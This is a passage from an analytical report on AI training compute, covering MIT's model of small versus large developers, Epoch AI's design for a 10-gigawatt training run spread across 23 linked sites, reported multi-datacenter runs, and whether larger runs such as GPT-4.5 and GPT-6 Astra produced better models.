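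Because the curve is shallow, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss only about 10% higher, but closing that gap takes ten times the compute or an equal gain from better methods. At Ord's rate of three times a year, better methods deliver a tenfold gain in about two years. Rivals with more compute use the new methods too, so the developer reaches the leader's old level two years late and does not catch up.

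### The MIT model of small budgets

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reach a more hopeful conclusion for small developers. AI News' *The AI Industry's Scaling Obsession Is Headed for a Cliff* (2025), a copy of a WIRED article, quotes Neil Thompson, one of the three researchers: "In the next five to 10 years, things are very likely to start narrowing." MIT News summarises their prediction as saying that more efficient methods will make models on modest hardware increasingly capable, while it will get harder for giant models to pull ahead.

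The paper compares two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps the same budget for every new model, and the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. Chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as productive. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, therefore grows 3.9 times a year for the small developer and 14 times for the large one. With t as the number of years, the formula for loss gives:

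gap in loss = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t))

The 0.85 is the avoidable loss that both models have at the start. The next table follows the two developers for 15 years.

| Years | Large developer's budget | Gap in loss | Large developer's avoidable loss, as a share of the small developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 37% |
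| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 14% |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 5% |

The gap widens quickly and then closes, even though the large developer ends up spending nearly 200 million times as much. With these inputs, the paper's equation puts the widest gap 3.3 years after the small budget was last enough to train a leading model. Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article for MIT's business school, puts it at roughly five years. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the gap should have been widest in the early to mid-2020s. With the older Kaplan exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

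Under the formula, both developers' losses approach the same floor, so the difference between them must eventually vanish, however fast the large developer grows. In the last column, however, the gap widens, and after ten years the large developer's model has only a seventh of the small one's avoidable loss. If usefulness depends on total loss, the two models are nearly equal, but if it depends on the rare and difficult text that remains to be learned, the large developer has moved further ahead.

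Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Very little text involves elementary arithmetic, for example, but a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text, so a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Small differences also matter more on long tasks. When the researchers modelled tasks that require several correct answers in a row, the large developer kept its advantage for longer. To take a simple case, a model with 99% reliability on each step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one with 97% reliability finishes it 5% of the time.

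They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, so it rises as the gap closes. Still, a gap of 0.20 takes only about 13 tokens to detect and a gap of 0.09 about 30, or a sentence or two. A human reader would need more text than the ideal observer, who can see the probabilities each model assigns.

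The MIT model also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8-times-a-year figure, says that recent innovations may bring little benefit at much smaller scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that support this. In tiny runs, all the innovations tested, combined, made training about 7.9 times as efficient as an older type of network called an LSTM. Extrapolated to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain was about 3,360 times. If better methods made the small developer's training only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the widest gap in the model would rise from 0.20 to 0.37, and the gap after ten years would triple to 0.26.

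Real data give the model mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best model available at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that their MMLU-Pro scores had converged. This shows what a customer with little money can use, but a cheap model may come from a company with a very large cluster. To judge what a small developer can train, they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute. On that measure the data were inconclusive, and the gap appeared constant or growing.

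Thompson's later work with Mertens is the strongest reply to the prediction. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. The best score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute accounts for 2.9, better methods shared by the whole field for 0.7 and the difference between the two companies for 0.3. The remainder is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than the regression predicts. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without superior access to compute.

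That result depends on uncertain figures. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much as Grok 4, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the gain. Compute also remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues left out every model whose figures came from the same source as GPT-4.5's. They excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use when answering. Their results therefore cover the period and the type of model for which the MIT prediction should work best.

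The two papers are compatible if small developers can match earlier best results with less and less compute while new best results still require the most compute. In that case, the MIT model describes how fast abilities spread but is a poor guide to who will have the best AI model.

### Small new models against large old ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, bases her case on comparisons between models. She points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, the best small models (13 billion parameters or fewer) improved from an average score of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Over the same period,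 more and more large models scored below the best small one.

Hooker credits better data and better methods after pre-training. Developers now remove duplicates and poor text from training data, teach models to follow instructions, and give them search engines and other tools. She also thinks today's model designs learn inefficiently, because small models already pick up common patterns and extra size goes mostly towards rare ones, at great expense. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her describing the results on practical tasks as "murky or inconsistent".

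These comparisons show that methods improved, but they do not show that size stopped helping. The large models in Hooker's examples date from 2022 and 2023 and the small ones from 2024, so the larger models are also older. Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B, the small model in her best-known example, on some 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than twice the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, which is about the size of BLOOM. Even so, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could have trained Llama-3 8B in about two days, which supports her view that a developer can build a good model without a very large cluster.

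Small models can also depend on large ones. Hooker notes that developers often use distillation, training a small model on text written by a larger "teacher" model. The small model's total does not include the compute used to train the teacher, and if nobody trained new teachers, this source of improvement would run out.

A proper test holds methods fixed and varies compute, which is roughly what Mertens and colleagues did. They found that both methods and compute had large effects. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as a typical small developer. But among models from the same developer and period, those with more compute still scored higher on average.

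Hooker has since made a stronger claim. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, quotes her as saying that most laboratories will not quadruple the size of their models each year because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". She has a commercial interest in the claim, since she raised the money for Adaption Labs, her new company, which aims to build models that need less compute. The claim is easier to test than her earlier comparisons. If the architecture has saturated, models that used much more compute should score hardly any better than others released at about the same time with similar methods.

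## The case that one training run can be spread over many sites

Some researchers accept that the best models need enormous training compute but deny that it must come from one campus. They think a company can split a run over several large sites if it joins them with dedicated fibre-optic cable and combines their work at every training step.

The method is ordinary data-parallel training, with whole sites in place of groups of chips. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of every batch proportional to its number of chips. A single campus using the same batch would make the same updates, so the model learns just as much from each operation. The drawback is that chips spend time waiting while the sites exchange gradients.

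Epoch AI published the most detailed version of this argument in October 2025, motivated by concern about electricity supply. John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest utility in the United States, had said that some places could supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI therefore asked whether a company could train one model using 10 gigawatts drawn from many places.

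### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. Grid operators keep many such plants for hours of peak demand. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most spare capacity at about 780 MW, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. The 23 plants have 10,031 MW of spare capacity in total, which leaves no margin. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants are unlikely to supply that much, and uses them only to show that the region has power on this scale.

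A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips needs about 196 kW, including its share of cooling and other overheads. Ten gigawatts can therefore run about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. Each rack performs 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% of that speed for 100 days, the total is:

51,000 × 3.6 × 10^17 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 5 × 10^28, about 100 times its estimate for Grok 4. The run would take 200 days in 16-bit arithmetic, which these chips perform at half the speed.

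The design's model would have 72 trillion parameters, compared with 2 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew. A real run of this size would probably use much of its compute for reinforcement learning, which is easier to split across sites. Epoch AI assumed the run was all pre-training because that is the hardest case to split.

With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step can last 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed the sites about 5% of that time, or roughly 250 milliseconds, to combine their adjustments. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, the run would take at most 105 days.

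The 23 sites form a ring of 4,800 km. Software cuts the full set of adjustments into 23 pieces. Partial sums of each piece travel round the ring in both directions, each site adds its own numbers as they pass, and the finished sums travel back to every site. The exchange takes about as long as one trip round the ring, and each link carries roughly one number per parameter in each direction. Two delays make up nearly all the time:

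- signal delay = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds
- transmission time = 72 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 × 10^15 bits per second = 192 milliseconds

The total is 216 milliseconds, and the switches add less than one more. Signals may take longer over real cable. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 km apart. That is roughly twice what Epoch AI's figure per kilometre implies. At the same ratio, the ring's signal delay would be about 50 milliseconds and the total 242, still just inside the target.

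The design needs 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Lockwood's reference page *multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive who said the company's long-distance AI network can carry up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of that. A single link with all of this capacity could exchange the adjustments for Behemoth in 80 milliseconds, but it would take 2.9 seconds to exchange those for the 72-trillion-parameter model.

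Each rack can send 28.8 terabits per second to the outside, so the smallest site, with about 1,530 racks, can send 44 petabits per second. Its two links in the ring need 12. A site needs at least about 420 racks (some 80 MW) to fill both links, even if the racks send nothing else. Special devices that combine the adjustments on site might halve that minimum.

Epoch AI's plan replaces one giant campus with 23 sites, and even the smallest, with about 110,000 chips, is a very large cluster by itself. The plan therefore does not help a developer that has only one modest site.

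### How much depends on the batch

A batch of 1.1 billion tokens is untested. Smaller batches require more training steps, and the sites must exchange data at each one. The table compares the 1.1 billion batch with the 300 million tokens that Schaipp's formula suggests and the 63 million that DeepSeek used. The model, the total number of training tokens and the 100 days of computing are the same in each case.

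| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Computing time per step | Days added at 6 petabits per second | Days added by signal delay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 300 million | 6.7 million | 1.3 seconds | 17 | 2 |
| 63 million | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | 79 | 9 |

These are worst cases, since chips can usually compute during part of the exchange. With batches of 300 million tokens, quadrupling the bandwidth would cut the delay from 17 days to under 6. With batches of 63 million, the signal delay alone exceeds the 5% allowance, and extra bandwidth cannot reduce it. The design therefore works well only if training can use very large batches.

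### What the network would cost

Epoch AI put the cost of the network at $410 million. Its inputs give the following.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying cable | 4,800 km at $53,314 per km | $256 million |
| Fibre | 117 pairs at $57 per km each | $32 million |
| Switches | 236 at each of 23 sites, at $21,599 each | $117 million |
| Whole network | | $405 million |
| Building the data centres | 7.4 GW of computing equipment at about $12 million per MW | $89 billion |
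| Racks of chips | 51,000 at $3 million each | $153 billion |

The arithmetic is correct, apart from rounding. The network costs about 0.5% as much as the buildings and 0.2% as much as the buildings and chips together.

Epoch AI's list of parts leaves out transceivers, though. Every 800-gigabit channel needs one at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Each six-petabit-per-second link takes 7,500 channels, so the 23 links need about 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI expects amplifiers along the route to add $2.4 million to $4.8 million. If its price of $500 to $1,000 per km applies to each fibre pair rather than to the whole cable, the amplifiers would cost 120 times as much, roughly $290 million to $580 million.

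Microsoft's reported fibre deals also suggest a higher cost. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had "signed deals north of $10 billion" with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Those deals may serve many purposes besides training. Even $10 billion would be only about 4% of the $242 billion for buildings and chips, so an error of this size would not change Epoch AI's conclusion.

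Using existing cable could save money and time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points to the large amount of "dark fibre" in the United States, cable that companies have laid but do not use.

### Runs that companies have reported

Google has done this longest. According to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google trained Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 of its own chips in several data centres. Each group split a copy of the model across its chips, and the groups processed different data in parallel. The network was fast enough for them to combine their updates at every step. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the company does not disclose how many locations it used.

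Google used the same approach for its next generations. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training over several groups of 8,960 chips in "multiple datacenters", but gives no distances. Epoch AI suspects that the sites were two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. It based this guess on the likely training compute, which implies 2 to 20 groups of chips drawing 20 to 200 MW. Even 200 MW is a fiftieth of the 10 GW in the design.

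The Gemini 2.5 run also gives some idea of how hardware failures affect a large synchronous run. Failures interrupted it several times an hour. Google's software continued the run on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed, and each interruption delayed it by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more with earlier software. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing.

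OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, but the distances between them are not public either. Lockwood's page quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply that describes training jobs occupying "multiple datacenters in the same grid". One grid can cover half a continent, so those datacenters could be far apart.

The best public evidence on training over long distances comes from Nvidia. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then with half of the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn. The chips in each data centre combined their adjustments locally, the two sites exchanged the results, and each site passed the totals back to its own chips. The software split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing. The chips reached 49% of their peak speed across the two sites, against 51% at one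 site, so splitting the run reduced throughput by about 4%.

This test shows that a delay of 21 milliseconds need not slow training much. It provides little evidence about bandwidth at the largest scale, because Epoch AI's design has about 1,200 times as many chips, 23 sites instead of two, and a model more than 200 times larger. Nvidia also sells the chips and network equipment that such runs would need.

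### Evidence that distance is costly

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, which simulated data-parallel training of GPT-3 on 8,192 chips at two sites. When the sites were up to 10 km apart, the chips did almost all of their communication while computing, so it added little time. At 1,000 km, a run on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels about 50% faster than in ordinary glass, reduced the slowdown to 17 times. The paper recommends distances of 10 to 100 km.

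The simulation probably conflicts with Nvidia's test because its sites synchronise separately for every layer of the model, so the delay recurs many times in a step. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and back. If the layers synchronise one after another, the delays add up to almost one second per step. A slowdown of 26 times would then imply a normal step of only about 40 milliseconds. The same delay would equal about a fifth of a 4.8-second step, and a developer can avoid most of it by sending the layers' adjustments together. Nvidia's measurement is also stronger evidence than a simulation of the same distance.

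The simulation does show a real difficulty. Distance slowed H100s far more than the older A100s, which slowed about fourfold at 1,000 km, because a faster chip finishes its work sooner and then waits. Larger models slowed less because they give the chips more to compute between exchanges. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller version of the simulation improved the overlap by less than one percentage point. The researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and they present low-delay fibre as the remedy.

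Other engineers doubt that synchronising over long distances is practical. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls it infeasible over a wide-area network, but also cites Gemini, which Google trained synchronously, as an example of training across data centres. Its claim of infeasibility is more plausible for shared or low-bandwidth connections than for dedicated ones. *GeoPipe* (2025) calls dedicated networks impractical because they cost too much and use their bandwidth poorly.

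The complaint about wasted bandwidth applies to Epoch AI's design. Each link would transmit for about 0.2 seconds in every 5 and sit idle 96% of the time. Spreading the exchange evenly over 4.8 seconds would take only 0.24 petabits per second, less than Microsoft's stated capacity. A real run would need more, because the final adjustments are ready only at the end of a step, but sending them in chunks, as Nvidia did, would achieve part of the reduction. Waste also matters less when the network is a small share of the total cost.

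### Networks that companies have announced

Microsoft has the most ambitious published plan. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network linking them to each other and to older AI supercomputers. The company says it added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. If that figure counts individual strands, it is about a sixth of the roughly 716,000 miles that Epoch AI's ring would need (4,800 km of cable with 120 fibre pairs).

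Microsoft has described the network as though it were already one machine. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a manager, describes a network of sites supporting a single training job, and the article says the sites can finish in weeks jobs that used to take months. Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across both sites, or gives a measured speed for such a run. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

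Construction has also been slower than the announcements suggested. Microsoft finished the first Wisconsin building only in June 2026, seven months after announcing the linked sites, and expects the second in 2028, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant* (2026). A Bloomberg report, summarised in CNA's *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032*, put Microsoft's capacity for AI chips at about 2 GW out of 12 in September 2026. The training run Epoch AI describes would need five times as much AI capacity.

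Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, say that Google's Virgo network can connect 134,000 of the company's newest training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. They report no training run on that scale.

Network engineers now call this kind of link "scale-across", to distinguish it from connections inside a rack or a data centre. Researchers from Ohio State University discussed such links at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical links for them. It also cautions that two clusters joined by fast links do not behave like one, because congestion and lost data can still hold up every chip.

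### Why companies still prefer one campus

Epoch AI expects companies to start by securing as much power as possible at each site, rather than by building a network like its own design, and to split a run only when they have no better option.

A synchronous run over many sites has more ways to fail. If each of 23 sites were available 99.5% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be available together only 89% of the time. Software like Google's could drop a failed site and continue, losing about 4% of the chips on average. Engineers would still have to save the model's state, schedule work and trace faults across sites too far apart to visit in a day.

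A company would also need enough skilled workers at every site and permits from many authorities, including permits for cable that crosses state lines. The $410 million does not include hiring or getting permits, which could delay a run by far more than the five days Epoch AI allows for synchronisation.

A single campus can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need constant, heavy traffic between all the chips, which distant sites cannot run. Epoch AI thinks current trends favour methods that tolerate slow links, but warns that a new technique could give single sites an advantage again.

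Power, however, is easier to get for many smaller sites than for one large one. Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity American power lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres if their operators cut consumption for about 22 hours a year. This spare capacity is scattered, which favours using many sites.

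Epoch AI expected companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to use networks of sites for runs above 10 GW. Colossus 2, a single campus, has since passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI has noted that companies plan to build several multi-gigawatt sites by 2030, even though training across campuses is becoming more feasible.

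## Whether larger training runs have kept producing better models

Spreading a training run over many sites is worthwhile only if the larger run produces a clearly better model. Lockwood and Ord both doubt that larger runs still do this at a reasonable price. The obvious test is to look at models from the past three and a half years, but their developers publish very little about the compute used to train them.

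### Compute and capability since GPT-4

The table covers seven leading models. Most of the compute figures are estimates by outsiders. The last column gives the Epoch Capabilities Index score for the three models that OpenAI numbered as new generations. Epoch AI calculates this score by combining results from many tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure | Epoch Capabilities Index |
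|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimate | 125.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 to 5 × 10^26, or 4 × 10^27 | Conflicting estimates | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Estimate | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Estimate, without a number | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | |
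| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | Estimate (OpenAI has stated the number of chips) | 167 |

The index scores come from two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The compute figures are less certain. Even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the New York Times gives 5 × 10^21 FLOP and Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10^21. For Grok 4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports claims ranging from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

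Astra used almost 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of about 3 times a year over three and a half years. Epoch AI found that compute for frontier models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, Astra would have used about 150 times as much as GPT-4.

The index rose faster after GPT-5 than before it. It gained 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (about 10 a year) and 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra (about 16 a year). Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. If GPT-5 was typical of them, most of the 50-fold increase in compute came after it, when scores rose fastest. That is what one would expect if larger runs still help. But this compares only three models, and OpenAI changed its methods over the same period.

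Grok 4 does not fit well with the pattern of larger training runs producing better models. It had the largest known training run when xAI released it, but Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result that its rivals reached with better methods.

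### Where the figure for Astra comes from

The figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP comes from Aatish Bhatia's New York Times feature *What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math* (15 October 2026). Internazionale's Italian translation, *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), calls the feature's figures estimates because the large AI companies do not give details of their training. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (2026) and Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) both trace the numbers to Epoch AI, so the many articles that repeat the figure are not independent evidence for it.

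Info Data explains that when a model's training compute is unpublished, Epoch AI can estimate it from the hardware or from the model's size and training data. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, so only the hardware method is possible for that model.

Some of the inputs are public. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called Astra "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave a matching number and said that the chips were of the Grace Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and its length at 90 to 120 days, without attributing the length to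 OpenAI. With GB200 chips at 40% of their peak speed, that gives:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 to 10.4) × 10^6 ≈ 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

The result agrees well with the feature, but the inputs are uncertain. The shares of chip speed in Epoch AI's records range from 17% to 55%, and across that range the same chips would perform between 3 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The figure probably includes reinforcement learning, though the feature's wording is unclear. Internazionale gives it as the total for training and describes pre-training as only the first phase. An estimate based on hardware includes all the arithmetic the chips did during the run, in any phase. Epoch AI also includes the later phases in training compute when it compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.5. If it did the same for Astra, pre-training alone took less than 10^27 FLOP, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much less.

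### What happened to GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. It cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input tokens and 15 times as much for output tokens. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

It is unclear how large the GPT-4.5 training run was. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative pre-training cost of about $200 million, but a footnote puts the cost slightly below the $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, these sums would have bought 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10 to 24 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

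Mertens and colleagues used a figure for GPT-4.5 about ten times higher, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, in their study of test scores. Brockman's remark makes that figure very hard to believe. If Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, GPT-4.5 used at most 100,000. The H100 was still the standard chip in 2025, and even at 55% of their peak speed for six months, 100,000 H100s would perform only about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

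The lower estimates support one explanation of the poor reception, that the step up from GPT-4 was too small. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a 100-fold increase removes 51% of the avoidable loss, while an increase of 10 to 24 times removes 30% to 39%. Users who expected a full generation's improvement got perhaps two thirds of it. But a small step does not explain why a larger model would do worse at coding than a smaller rival.

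That result makes more sense if training methods mattered more than size. By early 2025, users could compare GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, which developers had trained with much more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helps most with mathematics and code, and GPT-4.5 had little of it. A model that gained mainly from pre-training would look worst on the tasks that most excited customers at the time, even if it had learned as much from its text as the scaling law predicted.

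OpenAI may instead have trained GPT-4.5 badly. Mertens and colleagues offer some support for this, since the model scored about 1.4 log-odds below what their regression predicts for its estimated compute. If it used only a tenth of that compute, the regression would predict a score 0.79 lower, and the gap would shrink to about 0.6. An overestimate of compute may therefore explain more than half of the apparent inefficiency. The comparison with reasoning models is the better-supported explanation, because OpenAI acted on it when it built GPT-5.

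### Why GPT-5 used less compute

According to Epoch AI, developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything that followed it. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute in the later stages, mainly to train models to reason. Tripling the compute for these stages improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was so small. Tripling a $2 million budget takes another $4 million, while tripling a $200 million budget takes another $400 million.

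Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while later training stays at $2 million, which cuts the total cost by 89%. Epoch warns that the factor of ten is based on limited data and varies from test to test. The estimate also covers only the final training run, not the many experiments before it.

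OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same later training, but Epoch AI thinks time was the main obstacle. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model. OpenAI also needed people to design good training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and the public had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Lower running costs may have been another motive, but Epoch AI was unsure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model on the output of a large one.

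A shortage of chips also discouraged a larger run. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. By one estimate, 44% of the company's compute was serving customers, which left about 280,000 chips for everything else. The run would have taken more than 70% of those for months. You called using that many for one run "pretty irresponsible".

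The location of the chips mattered too. Transformer reports that xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single site large enough for such a run in 2025. Other companies would have had to link several sites, which Transformer describes as less efficient. This is some of the best evidence that a shortage of very large clusters can limit the size of a run, but the shortage was only one of several obstacles, and companies also had cheaper ways to improve their models.

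Epoch AI expected those cheaper ways to improve models to run out. It cited an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pre-training compute, reasoning training would match it after eight months, and tripling either would then take the same amount of extra compute. A developer that wanted a better model would then have to enlarge the whole run. New sites, including Abilene, were also about to open. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

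The prediction appears to have been right. The lower estimates put Astra's compute at two to five times that of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI made both the prediction and the estimates, but Brockman's chip count supports the same conclusion. You's forecast that no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would appear before 2027 is consistent with Astra if Astra's total includes a large amount of reinforcement learning.

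### Mythos and Astra as evidence

People who think scaling up pre-training still improves models often point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from full release because of the risk that people would use it for cyberattacks. Some people on AI forums argue that Anthropic built a series of earlier Claude models by adding reinforcement learning to one pre-trained model, then pre-trained a much larger one for Mythos. They say the added size caused the jump in ability.

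This may be true, but outsiders don't know how much compute Mythos took or how well a smaller model would have done with the same later training. In *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, Tangermann quotes Anthropic's response to a rival's boast about computing capacity. The company described a deal with Google and Broadcom as its largest compute commitment so far and part of its "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". Anthropic clearly expects to use more compute, but it also needs chips to serve customers, and the statement does not explain how it trained Mythos.

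An OpenAI memo claimed that "each new generation of infrastructure lets us train more capable models". Tangermann puts 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI and 1.4 for Anthropic. Anthropic therefore built Mythos after a year with about a quarter less capacity than OpenAI, so a moderate lead in total capacity did not guarantee a lead in models.

Astra is better evidence because its compute is roughly known. Its training run was the largest known at the time, and it clearly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scoring 6 points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It only tied with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's best model, whose compute is unknown, though it cost about 40% as much per task. Infobae lists several tests on which Fable 5.1 did better than Astra.

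Astra has also avoided the commercial failure of GPT-4.5. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.5 carried a much larger premium over GPT-4o. Prices don't directly show what a model costs to run, and Astra runs on newer chips. Still, a training run probably two to five times as large produced a model that was not too expensive to sell, which weakens Lockwood's use of GPT-4.5 as a warning about very large models in general.

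It is unclear how much the larger run itself contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, which both critics and supporters of larger runs can accept.

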